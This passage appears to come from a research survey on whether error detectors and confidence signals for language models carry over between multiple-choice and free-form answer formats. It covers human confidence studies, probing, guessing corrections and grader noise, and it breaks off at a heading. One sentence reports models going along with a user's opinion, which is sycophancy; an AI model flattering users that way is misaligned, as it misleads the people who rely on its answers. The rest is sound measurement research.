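Here *θ* is the person's ability and *ε* is chance error. The loading *λ* is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability, and the intercept *τ* is the expected score at zero ability on the chosen scale.

The lowest level requires the same structure, meaning that the same questions depend on the same abilities in both settings. The next level also requires the same loadings, so that a given increase in ability raises the score by the same amount in both. The third adds equal intercepts, so that a person can expect the same score in either setting.

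Much of the research on test formats establishes only the weaker of these levels of equivalence. People score higher when they are given answer options, so the intercepts usually aren't equal across formats.

A similar model works for a detector if *θ* is replaced by a variable *w*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The intercept is then the average score of right answers, and the loading is the average score of wrong answers minus that of right ones. If the two formats have the same structure, wrong answers score higher on average in both. Equal loadings roughly correspond to ranking transfer, and equal loadings and intercepts together to threshold transfer.

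To see how rough the match is, suppose right answers average 30 and wrong answers 60 on a raw scale, each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the detector flags any score above 55.

| What changes in the new format | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 60% | 11% |
| Every score rises by 15 | 0.86 | 84% | 31% |
| The gap shrinks from 30 to 15 | 0.70 | 31% | 11% |
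| The standard deviation doubles | 0.70 | 55% | 27% |
| The gap and the standard deviation both double | 0.86 | 81% | 27% |

Adding 15 to every score changes only the intercept. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but the old threshold gives almost three times as many false alarms. Shrinking the gap changes the loading and makes the ranking worse. Both results are what we would expect from the ladder.

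But more noise can worsen the ranking even if the loading and the intercept stay the same. Doubling the standard deviation lowers the AUROC as much as halving the gap does. Some testers also check for equal error variance, which would catch this. However, a detector can fail the checks on both loading and error variance and still rank answers as well as before, for example when the gap and the noise both double.

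A detector's calibration can change even when its behavior on right and wrong answers does not, because the chance that an answer with a given score is wrong depends partly on what share of all answers are wrong.

### Confidence in recalled and recognized answers

The closest human counterpart of an error detector is a person's confidence in each answer. This confidence varies between answers, so it can help locate individual mistakes, which a total score can't do.

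Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, measured how well students could tell their right answers from their wrong ones in both formats. They gave 71 undergraduates at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Each correct answer was a single word or a proper name. They randomly assigned about half of the students to write each answer on a blank line and the rest to choose from five options.

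The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then retook the test with the option to skip questions. Right answers earned money and wrong ones lost it. The penalty equaled the reward for some students and was ten times as large for others.

| | Recall | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no skipping | 46.7% | 63.5% |
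| Average confidence, no skipping | 50% | 67% |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gamma (confidence and correctness) | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Variation in correctness that confidence explains | 61% | 30% |
| Accuracy of volunteered answers, small penalty | 76.4% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy of volunteered answers, large penalty | 88.1% | 91.1% |

The calibration error is essentially the ECE, calculated for each student and then averaged. On this test, it was the same in both formats, and both groups overestimated their accuracy by about three percentage points.

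It did affect discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gamma measures discrimination using pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same student, leaving out pairs with equal confidence ratings. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating minus the share in which the wrong answer does. A gamma of 0.87 means the right answer had the higher rating in 93.5% of these pairs, compared with 84% when students were given options.

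These are within-person results, since each student's ratings were compared only with that student's other ratings. But the two formats had different students, so the experiment shows how well confidence works in each format without testing anyone in both.

Koriat and Goldsmith attribute the better discrimination in recall to more extreme ratings. The two groups claimed complete certainty about equally often, 618 times in recall and 678 times with options, but the recall group used the lowest rating 635 times and the other group only 273 times. The lowest rating was 0% in recall and 20% with options, which is the chance of guessing correctly. A student who can't think of a plausible name in recall can be almost sure of being wrong, but with five options the same student will guess right about one time in five and can't tell which guesses were correct.

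Koriat and Goldsmith use a simulation to show why extreme confidence ratings are useful even if calibration stays the same. They imagine a person whose candidate answers are right half the time and whose confidence is perfectly calibrated. If every rating is 50%, skipping questions can't improve accuracy. If the ratings are spread evenly over 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, answering only at 70% or above raises accuracy to 85% but loses 38% of the right answers. If every rating is either 0% or 100%, the person can skip every wrong answer without losing any right ones.

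The students used their confidence to decide which answers to volunteer. Their confidence averaged 89% for answers they volunteered and 29% for those they withheld. They relied on it more than its accuracy justified, especially on multiple-choice questions, where the gamma correlation was 0.93 between confidence and volunteering but 0.68 between confidence and correctness. In recall, the two correlations were 0.97 and 0.87.

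In three earlier experiments, which Koriat and Goldsmith published in 1994, recall and recognition led to virtually identical accuracy on volunteered answers once both groups could skip questions. The 1996 results suggest how this can happen. When the students had to answer everything, those with options were ahead by 17 percentage points. Their lead fell to 8 points with the small penalty and 3 points with the large one. The recall group had more mistakes to remove, but its confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong, a difference that is easy to miss when looking only at final accuracy.

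Confidence works relatively well for recalling a name, because nothing comes to mind when memory fails. Readers get less warning when they misunderstand a passage. In one experiment in *Sometimes Adults Miss the Main Ideas and Do Not Realize It* (Pressley, Ghatala and colleagues, 1990), students answered questions about a passage and could reread it if they thought an answer might be wrong. They generally chose sensibly when to reread for factual details, but they rarely reread for questions about the theme, even when their answers were wrong.

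In a second experiment, Pressley and colleagues asked for confidence ratings instead, and the students were highly confident in most of their answers, including wrong ones. Short-answer questions made them only slightly more aware of their comprehension problems than multiple-choice questions did. That difference is in the same direction as Koriat and Goldsmith's result, but the kind of question seems to have mattered more than whether it was short-answer or multiple-choice. A reader who has misunderstood a passage can still come up with a theme for it, and that theme probably feels as right to them as a correct one would.

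### Overconfidence in choices and intervals

Calibration depends much more on format when people estimate quantities. A researcher can ask people which of two countries has more inhabitants and how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, or ask for a range that they are 90% sure contains a country's population. In three experiments, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999, *Overconfidence*) found little general overconfidence with two-choice questions but a great deal with ranges. Their methods were designed to exclude the apparent overconfidence that arises statistically whenever judgments are imperfect.

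Overconfidence in their experiments also varied with the subject of the questions, though not systematically with difficulty, and some people were consistently more overconfident than others. A habitually confident person may still give the lowest ratings to the answers most likely to be wrong. Confidence then ranks that person's answers well, but a threshold that works for everyone else would miss most of that person's mistakes.

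Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, propose that intervals are so much worse because people accurately describe the examples they remember but treat that small sample as the whole population. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, worked through the idea using Burma's population as an example.

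A person who doesn't know an Asian country's population might recall the populations of four others as a guide. To give an interval with a 50% chance of containing the answer, the person takes the middle half of this sample. But small samples tend to be less spread out than the population they come from. With four examples from a bell curve, the interval would contain only 39% of the true values even if the sample had the right average. Its average will usually be off too, which lowers the share to 34%.

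Suppose instead that someone else proposes an interval, and the person only judges how likely it is to contain Burma's population. The person can recall the populations of four countries and count how many fall inside. The count is noisy but about right on average. So the same memories lead to severe overconfidence when people produce an interval but very little when they judge one.

Hansson and colleagues tested this prediction on 40 students, using the populations of 188 countries. Twenty students produced intervals at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%, with 40 intervals at each level. The other twenty judged the probability that the same intervals contained the right figure. This is like a stem-equivalent comparison for confidence, because the country and the interval stay the same and only the task changes.

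The students who judged the intervals were significantly less overconfident than those who had produced them, and they became more overconfident when they then produced intervals of their own. Even as judges, they overestimated by about 10 percentage points, while the simplest version of the model predicts almost no bias. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have remembered some of the same countries, which would make the judges share the producers' errors.

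Later work largely supports the format effect, but researchers disagree about its cause. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found in two experiments that the overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the intervals. Four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) supported the sampling model, including its odd prediction that people sometimes guess values they know to be the least likely. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, argue instead that people are aware of how much they don't know but don't know how to widen their estimates to allow for it.

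The interval studies show that a person with the same knowledge can appear well or badly calibrated depending on the form of the reply. They don't show that people are generally overconfident when they produce their own answers. In the interval task, the researcher sets the confidence level and the person adjusts the answer to fit it. Koriat and Goldsmith's students instead answered first and then rated their confidence, and their calibration was the same whether they produced a name or picked one. The interval studies also measure only calibration, so a person whose intervals are all too narrow might still know which of them are the most doubtful.

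### Using one format to predict another

In all these experiments, people judged their confidence within the format they were working in. A detector that learns from multiple-choice answers and then runs on free text is more like a student who recognizes every term in the lecture notes and concludes that the essay exam will go well. According to the National Research Council's *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994), self-assessment is particularly likely to go wrong when people use recognition, familiarity or fluency to predict how well they will recall or produce something unaided.

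The National Research Council describes an anagram experiment that shows how easily the useful signal can disappear. People judged how hard it would be for others to unscramble words such as "fscar". Those who solved the anagrams themselves based their ratings largely on how long it had taken them. Others saw the solution, "scarf", immediately before the anagram, so they had to rely on rules, such as that rare words are harder. Their ratings were only weakly related to how long the anagrams took people who had not seen the solutions.

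Some of the anagram solvers had earlier read half of the solutions in a list of words. They solved those anagrams faster, so they wrongly rated them as easier for everyone. Even these distorted ratings predicted difficulty better than the rules did. A list of answer options reveals less than a solution does, because it mixes the right answer with wrong ones, but it also spares people some of the search they would otherwise use to judge how hard the question is.

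## How language models answer with options and without them

To answer a multiple-choice question, a language model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter. It can fail at either step. Even if its activations clearly favor "energy" as the answer to the question about heat, light and sound, it gets the question wrong if it outputs the letter for "matter". Without options, the model doesn't have to match its answer to a letter, but it has to come up with "energy" itself.

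### Choosing an option and finding its letter

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for these two steps in two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 four-option school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset and 100 trivial questions whose prompts give the answer away, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" A model computes activations at every token of its prompt, so Wong and colleagues could train probes at different points and see when each piece of information appears.

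Their first probe used the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. It was weak in the early layers but worked well in the later ones. Without retraining, it also separated chosen from rejected options on the color questions, with an AUROC of 1.0 across the middle and late layers of both models. The models apparently start evaluating an option as soon as they have processed it.

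A second probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. It succeeded at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer" in the prompt. To test whether the model had already chosen a letter or only an option, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the option texts in their original order, so that a list might run C, A, D, B. At the end of the list, the probe could still predict the position of the chosen text but not its letter. Just before the model's answer, the reverse was true. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterward.

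A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Wong and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on an original prompt and on an altered one with the correct letter or the correct text swapped. They then copied the part of the activations that the probe reads from the original run into the altered one, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

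$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here *ℓ* is the model's raw score for the original answer's letter. A faithfulness of 0 means that the copying had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the score. Faithfulness was close to 0 at the end of the list and rose above 1 at the opening bracket directly before the letter. So a researcher can read the model's choice at the end of the list, but changing the signal there barely affects which letter the model outputs.

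The two steps are not completely separate. Wong and colleagues patched only the first probe's signal, at the line breaks after individual options. In the Llama model, with the letters swapped, faithfulness was 0.87 when they matched options by letter and −0.01 when they matched them by text, so some information about letters must already be present at those line breaks.

These results come from two small models and one prompt layout, with no reasoning before the answer. A model that reasons at length first may work differently. If the results hold more widely, the token at which a detector reads the activations matters a great deal, because the activations just before a multiple-choice answer largely encode which letter comes next, and a free-form answer has no equivalent.

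### Probes that beat the model's own choice

Wong and colleagues' probes predict the model's choice, whether or not that choice is correct. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe to predict the model's choice and another to predict the correct option, both from activations at the last token of the prompt. If the second probe is right more often than the model, the activations contain information about the correct answer that the model's choice doesn't reflect. Park and colleagues call this the knowledge-prediction gap.

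| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe on Qwen | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 32.6% | 36.6% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

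The gap is about 20 points on TruthfulQA but almost zero on ordinary knowledge tests, where a linear probe adds little information beyond the model's own choice.

Unused knowledge may not fully explain even the large gaps. The probe learns from an answer key, so it can also learn what right answers tend to look like. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and it reached 83% on a newer version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. In BBQ, the correct answer to about half of the questions is that the text doesn't say. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, so a probe could do much better by choosing it more often. Park and colleagues suggest instead that a bias toward definite answers keeps the models from using their knowledge, though both explanations could be partly right.

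Park and colleagues also tried to close the gap. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the activations *h* that brings the two probes into agreement. Leaving out constant terms, it solves

$$\min_{h'} \lVert h' - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_{\text{choice}}^{\top} h' = W_{\text{correct}}^{\top} h$$

where each *W* holds the weights of one probe. In its best setting, KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. This shows that the activations can steer the model's choice, but it doesn't settle where the probe's advantage comes from. Steering a model toward a probe that had learned a shortcut would raise its accuracy too.

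The most relevant test of a change in format removed the answer options but kept the steering. Qwen's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, barely changed on BBQ-Age (89.7% to 89.9%), and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. The gain on TruthfulQA is surprising because the probes' outputs stand for numbered options, which the free-form prompt doesn't contain. Park and colleagues conclude that the probes must have found something more abstract than option labels. They may be right, but a gain of 2.5 points on one benchmark is weak evidence.

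### What the list of options gives away

A model given a list of options only has to separate one correct answer from a few wrong ones. This is easier if the wrong ones differ systematically from the correct one, for example in length or style.

Other multiple-choice tests have the same problem as TruthfulQA. Without seeing the questions, Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing gives 10%. It scored 51% on a ten-option test about images without seeing the images or the questions. Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse.

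However, the classifier had trained on thousands of lists of options to find such patterns. The same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options without training it first. A model that sees the question may not use these shortcuts. Still, some correct letters probably come from eliminating implausible options, and a grader cannot tell those from letters that reflect knowledge.

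A list of options can also make a question harder. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct option, and then to answer the rewritten question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.15. Some of the failures may have been bad rewrites that left a correct option in the list. But when a model failed on a sound rewrite, it picked an option it had just made incorrect, which it could do only because the option was listed.

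### Errors that exist in only one format

Two other errors can occur when a model chooses from a list of options but not when it writes a free-form answer. The model can select the right option but output the wrong letter. It can also favor a particular letter or position regardless of what the options say. Wong and colleagues cite several earlier studies of this bias, including some that found a preference for "A".

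Elimination is harder to detect because it produces correct answers. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, most of them with X-rays or scans. In one multiple-choice case, they deliberately paired the image with a misleading medical history. All seven systems chose the correct option, so an automatic grader would have given them full marks, but three had misread the image.

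When a language model answers in free form, it can invent wrong details. In one case, a 73-year-old woman had knee pain after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture near the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, based on the same X-ray.

Free-form answers also allow omissions. Another X-ray showed fractures in the thigh bone and the kneecap, and only two of the seven systems found both. A system that reports only the thigh fracture has written nothing false, but a doctor who relied on its answer would leave the kneecap untreated. It is hard to say which words an error detector should flag in such an answer.

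Unlike multiple-choice answers, which are either right or wrong, long answers can be partly right, so some researchers give them partial credit. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,080 questions about long recordings, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. They grade the open-ended responses against a list of criteria, in which the direct answer has a weight of 1 and each supporting detail has a weight of 0.5. A response with the direct answer and one of two supporting details would score 1.5 out of 2, or 75%.

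A system can also avoid committing to one answer when it responds in free form. Sharma and colleagues note that some systems passed a free-response case by mentioning every reasonable treatment, then failed when they had to pick one.

### The same questions with and without options

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the day's BBC stories in six languages. For one day in April 2026, they asked each question both with five answer options and without any. Five chatbots answered 150 questions each and the sixth answered 100, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Three language models graded the free-form answers, and all three agreed on 805 of them.

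The chatbots got 86.9% right with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which model graded the answers. The gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model. But the six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever model was the grader.

The mistakes did change, though. About 13% of the answers were wrong with options and about 29% without. Even if every question that a chatbot missed with options was also one it missed without them, those questions would account for only 13 of the 29 points. So more than half of the free-form mistakes were on questions that the same chatbot had answered correctly from the list. These error rates imply that the grade changed in at least 16% and at most 42% of the 850 pairs.

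The five invented examinees showed this same pattern, keeping their ranks while making different mistakes. It is especially likely when models differ widely in ability, as these did. The models' scores on Suzgun and colleagues' main multiple-choice test ranged from 69% to 96%. Many individual answers can change between right and wrong without closing a gap that large.

Rankings aren't always this stable. Chandak and colleagues graded free-form answers instead of multiple-choice ones and found that several models changed rank significantly. *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history knowledge, reports that no model ranked consistently across seven question formats. This is weaker evidence about the effect of format, because each of the test's 871 questions appears in only one format, so the questions differ between formats too.

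### How often the grades agree

Chandak and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in multiple-choice and free-form versions. A rule-based program can check the free-form answers, so their grades are very reliable. The researchers calculated Scott's π, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two sets of grades are identical.

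The multiple-choice grades agreed with the free-form grades at only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them. Noisy grading of free text can't explain these disagreements, because a small language model that graded the same free-form answers against a reference answer agreed with the program at 0.97. A far larger model that judged the answers without a reference reached only 0.72, so reference answers matter here.

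Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as solved in a given format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. The model GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of their test questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. Of the questions it solved in at least one format, then, it solved just 16% in all four. For a larger version of the model, that share was 29%.

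These percentages somewhat exaggerate the inconsistency. A model can solve half of the true/false questions by guessing, which inflates the number solved in at least one format. The effect of extra training is easier to interpret. When Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B on more multiple-choice questions, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its open-ended accuracy stayed at 26.6%. Evidently, a model can get better at answering from a list without getting better at answering on its own. Training on all four formats raised open-ended accuracy to 34.2%.

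### When removing the options helps

Answer options usually raise scores, but not always. Park and colleagues' results for Qwen, without any steering, differ in direction from one benchmark to the next:

| Benchmark | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 41.7% |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 91.6% |

The reversal on GSM8K probably occurred because the model could reason through the free-form problems before answering but had to choose a multiple-choice answer immediately. The format changed how much computation the model could do before answering, and a detector trained on its multiple-choice mistakes would have to detect quite different mistakes in free-form answers.

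*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested five models on 220 matched questions, also found effects in both directions. Scores on MMLU were 9.2 points higher with options, but scores on BBQ were higher without them, with every model giving an unbiased answer at least 97.5% of the time. The models were also less likely to go along with a user's opinion in free-form answers. One explanation the paper offers is that the free-form prompt doesn't show the flattering answer as an option.

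The largest drop without options comes from a test with conflicting evidence. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) gives a model a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and asks a factual question about it. It then replaces one or more of the three with material about something else. One of the five options is always to decline to answer.

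For two related Qwen models, removing the options lowered accuracy from about 90% to 66% when the video, sound and text matched. When two of the three had been replaced, removing the options lowered accuracy from about 66% to 6%. The options may have helped because they narrow down what the question could be about. If the video shows a piano, the sound is thunder, the text describes a dog, and only the answer about the dog is among the options, the model can tell which source to trust.

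Al Nazi and colleagues say that the pattern of difficulty is the same in both formats. This is true when they replace only one source, but part of the pattern reverses when they replace two. Leaving only the text unaltered gave the two models their highest accuracy with options, about 80%, and their lowest without options, 0.8% to 4.3%. A detector that learned from the multiple-choice results to trust answers supported only by the text would have been wrong about almost all such answers in the free-form results.

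### Sixteen changed verdicts in ClinEdge

Six of the patients in ClinEdge appear in both formats, with the same images. Seven systems answered each version, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts:

| | Passed free response | Failed free response |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed multiple choice** | 2 | 6 |
| **Failed multiple choice** | 10 | 24 |

The verdict changed between formats in 16 of the 42 pairs, or 38%. The pass rates were 8 out of 42 with options and 12 out of 42 without. If results in the two formats were unrelated, those rates would produce about 15 changes. So in this small sample, a pass with options did not help predict a pass without them.

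But six of the ten changes in favor of free response came from one patient with a neck problem. All seven systems passed that case in free response, but only one passed it with options. Without this patient, ten of 35 verdicts changed, six in favor of multiple choice and four in favor of free response. Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 53% for the share of verdicts that changed across all 42 pairs. The real uncertainty is larger, because the pairs come from only six patients and the systems tended to fail on the same cases.

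The grading standards also differed. A multiple-choice answer passed only if it had both the correct option and sound reasoning, while a free-response answer passed if the care it proposed would have been acceptable. Each system also answered each version only once. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the same system sometimes answered the same case differently on another day, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if the format had stayed the same. Without repeated runs in each format, there is no way to tell how many of the 16 changes the format caused.

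## How guessing, grading and error rates change a detector's results

A detector can work equally well in two formats and still get different test results. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question sometimes picks the right letter by luck. Someone has to grade free-form answers and will make some mistakes. The share of wrong answers also usually differs between the two formats.

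### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40 at random. About 10 of the guesses will be right, so the model scores about 70. Suppose also that its error detector gives every guess a higher score than every other answer. The detector then ranks all 30 wrong answers above the 60 that weren't guessed. But it can't tell the wrong guesses from the 10 lucky ones, because the model picked both at random, so it ranks a wrong guess above a lucky one only about half the time.

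More generally, let *K* be the share of answers that the model knows and *c* the success rate of its guesses. The share of right answers that the model actually knew is

$$f = \frac{K}{K + (1-K)\,c}$$

The detector wins every comparison between a wrong answer and a known one, and half of those between a wrong answer and a lucky guess:

$$\text{AUROC} = f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

In the example, *f* is 60/70, or 0.86, and the AUROC is 0.93. If guesses never succeed without options, *c* is 0, *f* is 1, and the same detector has an AUROC of 1. The ceiling is lowest when the model knows little and the questions have few options:

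| Share of answers known | Ten options | Four options | True/false | No options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

A mediocre AUROC on a hard multiple-choice exam may therefore reflect the exam more than the detector. Lucky guesses also lower the AUROC of imperfect detectors. If a detector ranks a randomly chosen guess above a randomly chosen known answer 85% of the time, its AUROC in the four-option example is 0.80.

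Lucky guesses also affect false alarms and calibration. A threshold that flags every guess has a false positive rate of 14% when the questions have options, because 10 of the 70 right answers are lucky guesses, and zero when they don't. A calibrated detector should give a guess an error probability of 0.75 when there are four options, but close to 1 when there are none.

### The guessing correction and its limits

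Testers have long used this know-or-guess model to adjust exam scores. On a test with *C* options per question, random guessing produces one right answer for every *C* − 1 wrong ones. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the resulting formula, in which *R* is the number of right answers and *W* the number of wrong ones:

$$\text{corrected score} = R - \frac{W}{C-1}$$

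For the model in the example, the corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60, the number of answers it knew. Dividing the corrected score by the raw score gives *f*, so a researcher who accepts the know-or-guess model can calculate a detector's ceiling from accuracy alone.

Item response theory, which models the chance that a person with a given ability answers a given question correctly, also allows for guessing. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, gives the usual form for multiple choice:

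$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-1.7a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong examinees from weak ones. The lower asymptote *c* is the success rate of someone with almost no ability. Replacing the logistic curve with *K* gives *c* + (1 − *c*)*K*, the accuracy of a model that either knows the answer or guesses. Harris suggests that setting *c* to zero might suit questions where examinees must supply the answer.

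All of this assumes that known answers are always right, that every guess has the same chance of success, and that the model knows the same things in both formats. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the idea that examinees either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Many people can rule out some options. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one wrong option from each. Guessing among the other three gives 5 right answers on average and a corrected score of 1⅔, instead of the zero expected from guessing among all four.

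Frary therefore warns against treating a corrected score as the score someone would get on a fill-in-the-blank test. For the news chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested, the formula gives a corrected score of 84%, but the chatbots got only 70% to 71% right without answer options.

Ruling out options raises *c* above one divided by the number of options, which lowers the detector's ceiling further. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find inconsistencies in scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct one of four options 57.6% of the time without seeing the relevant part of the paper. If a model knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest with that success rate, the ceiling would be 0.86. Rewriting the options in a uniform structured format cut the success rate to 34.0%, which would raise the ceiling to 0.91.

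A model can also be confidently mistaken. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) shows that misinformed examinees can expect to score lower than completely ignorant ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, note that a language model's chance of answering correctly can fall below the guessing rate when a wrong option is attractive.

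Confident mistakes lower a detector's AUROC in both formats. Suppose that the model has learned wrong answers to 10 of its 40 unknown questions and that the detector can't tell these answers from known ones. Its AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.79 with options and from 1 to 0.88 without them. Removing the options eliminates lucky guesses, but the model still gives the wrong answers it has learned.

### Disagreement between graders

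Free-form answers need a grader to decide, for example, whether "types of energy" counts as "energy". *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied calibration in more than 100 languages and used mainly multiple choice, partly to avoid this problem. The paper points out that automatic graders of free text often disagree and that the choice of grader can reverse a study's conclusions.

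Answer keys can also be wrong. Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to look for bad keys in seven benchmarks with fixed options. Their method flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions, and a language model that reviewed the flagged keys classified 81% of them as wrong or debatable.

Most studies of detectors for free text rely on automatic grading. Ilia and Aziz (*A Tale of Two Error Categories*, 2026) reviewed 67 papers and found that 61 graded answers automatically. Only 14 of those 61 checked the grader against human grades.

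Human graders sometimes disagree, especially when a question has several right answers. The answer to "Who won the World Cup?" depends on the sport and the year, and a list of reference answers may not include the one the model gives. Ilia and Aziz had two people grade the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Scott's π. Kappa was 0.88 for trivia questions and 0.75 for deliberately ambiguous ones.

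Automatic graders vary widely in quality. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), people agreed with only 74% of GPT-4o-mini's "wrong" grades, but this was a harder test because the sample deliberately included answers on which two automatic graders disagreed.

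The other grader in that comparison was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. People agreed with only 40% of its "wrong" grades. Researchers often count an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3. If the reference answer is "Stockholm", then "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm" scores 0.29 and would count as wrong because it is a full sentence.

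### Random grading errors

Random grading errors pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, show that if a grader reverses each label with probability *p*, a true AUROC of *A* becomes *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. If *p* is 10%, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82.

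Their formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a general version:

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,A + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

Here *α* is the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and *β* is the share of answers marked right that are really wrong.

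The same grader distorts the measured AUROC more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong and the grader reverses 10% of the labels. It correctly marks 90 of the wrong answers as wrong, but it also marks 90 of the 900 right answers as wrong. Half of the answers marked wrong are then right, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.70. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.63.

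Labels for long answers can be even noisier. Obeso and colleagues measured their grader's error rates. At those rates, if the grader's mistakes were random and 10% of entities were wrong, a true AUROC of 0.90 would also be measured as about 0.63.

With enough answers, random grading errors don't change the order of detectors, but they lower the AUROC of the best detectors the most. When right and wrong answers are equally common, reversing 10% of the grades at random lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.82 and one of 0.60 to 0.58.

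Ilia and Aziz found a similar pattern when comparing seven detectors on short answers from four small models. With human grades, the best detector for one model's trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.92. Even reasonably accurate automatic graders lowered that AUROC by 0.11 on average, but lowered the fourth-best detector's by only 0.03. Under the least accurate graders, the best detector by human grades often ranked fourth to sixth. Each comparison used only 100 answers, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but random label errors alone should not reorder detectors so often.

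### When the grader and the detector share a bias

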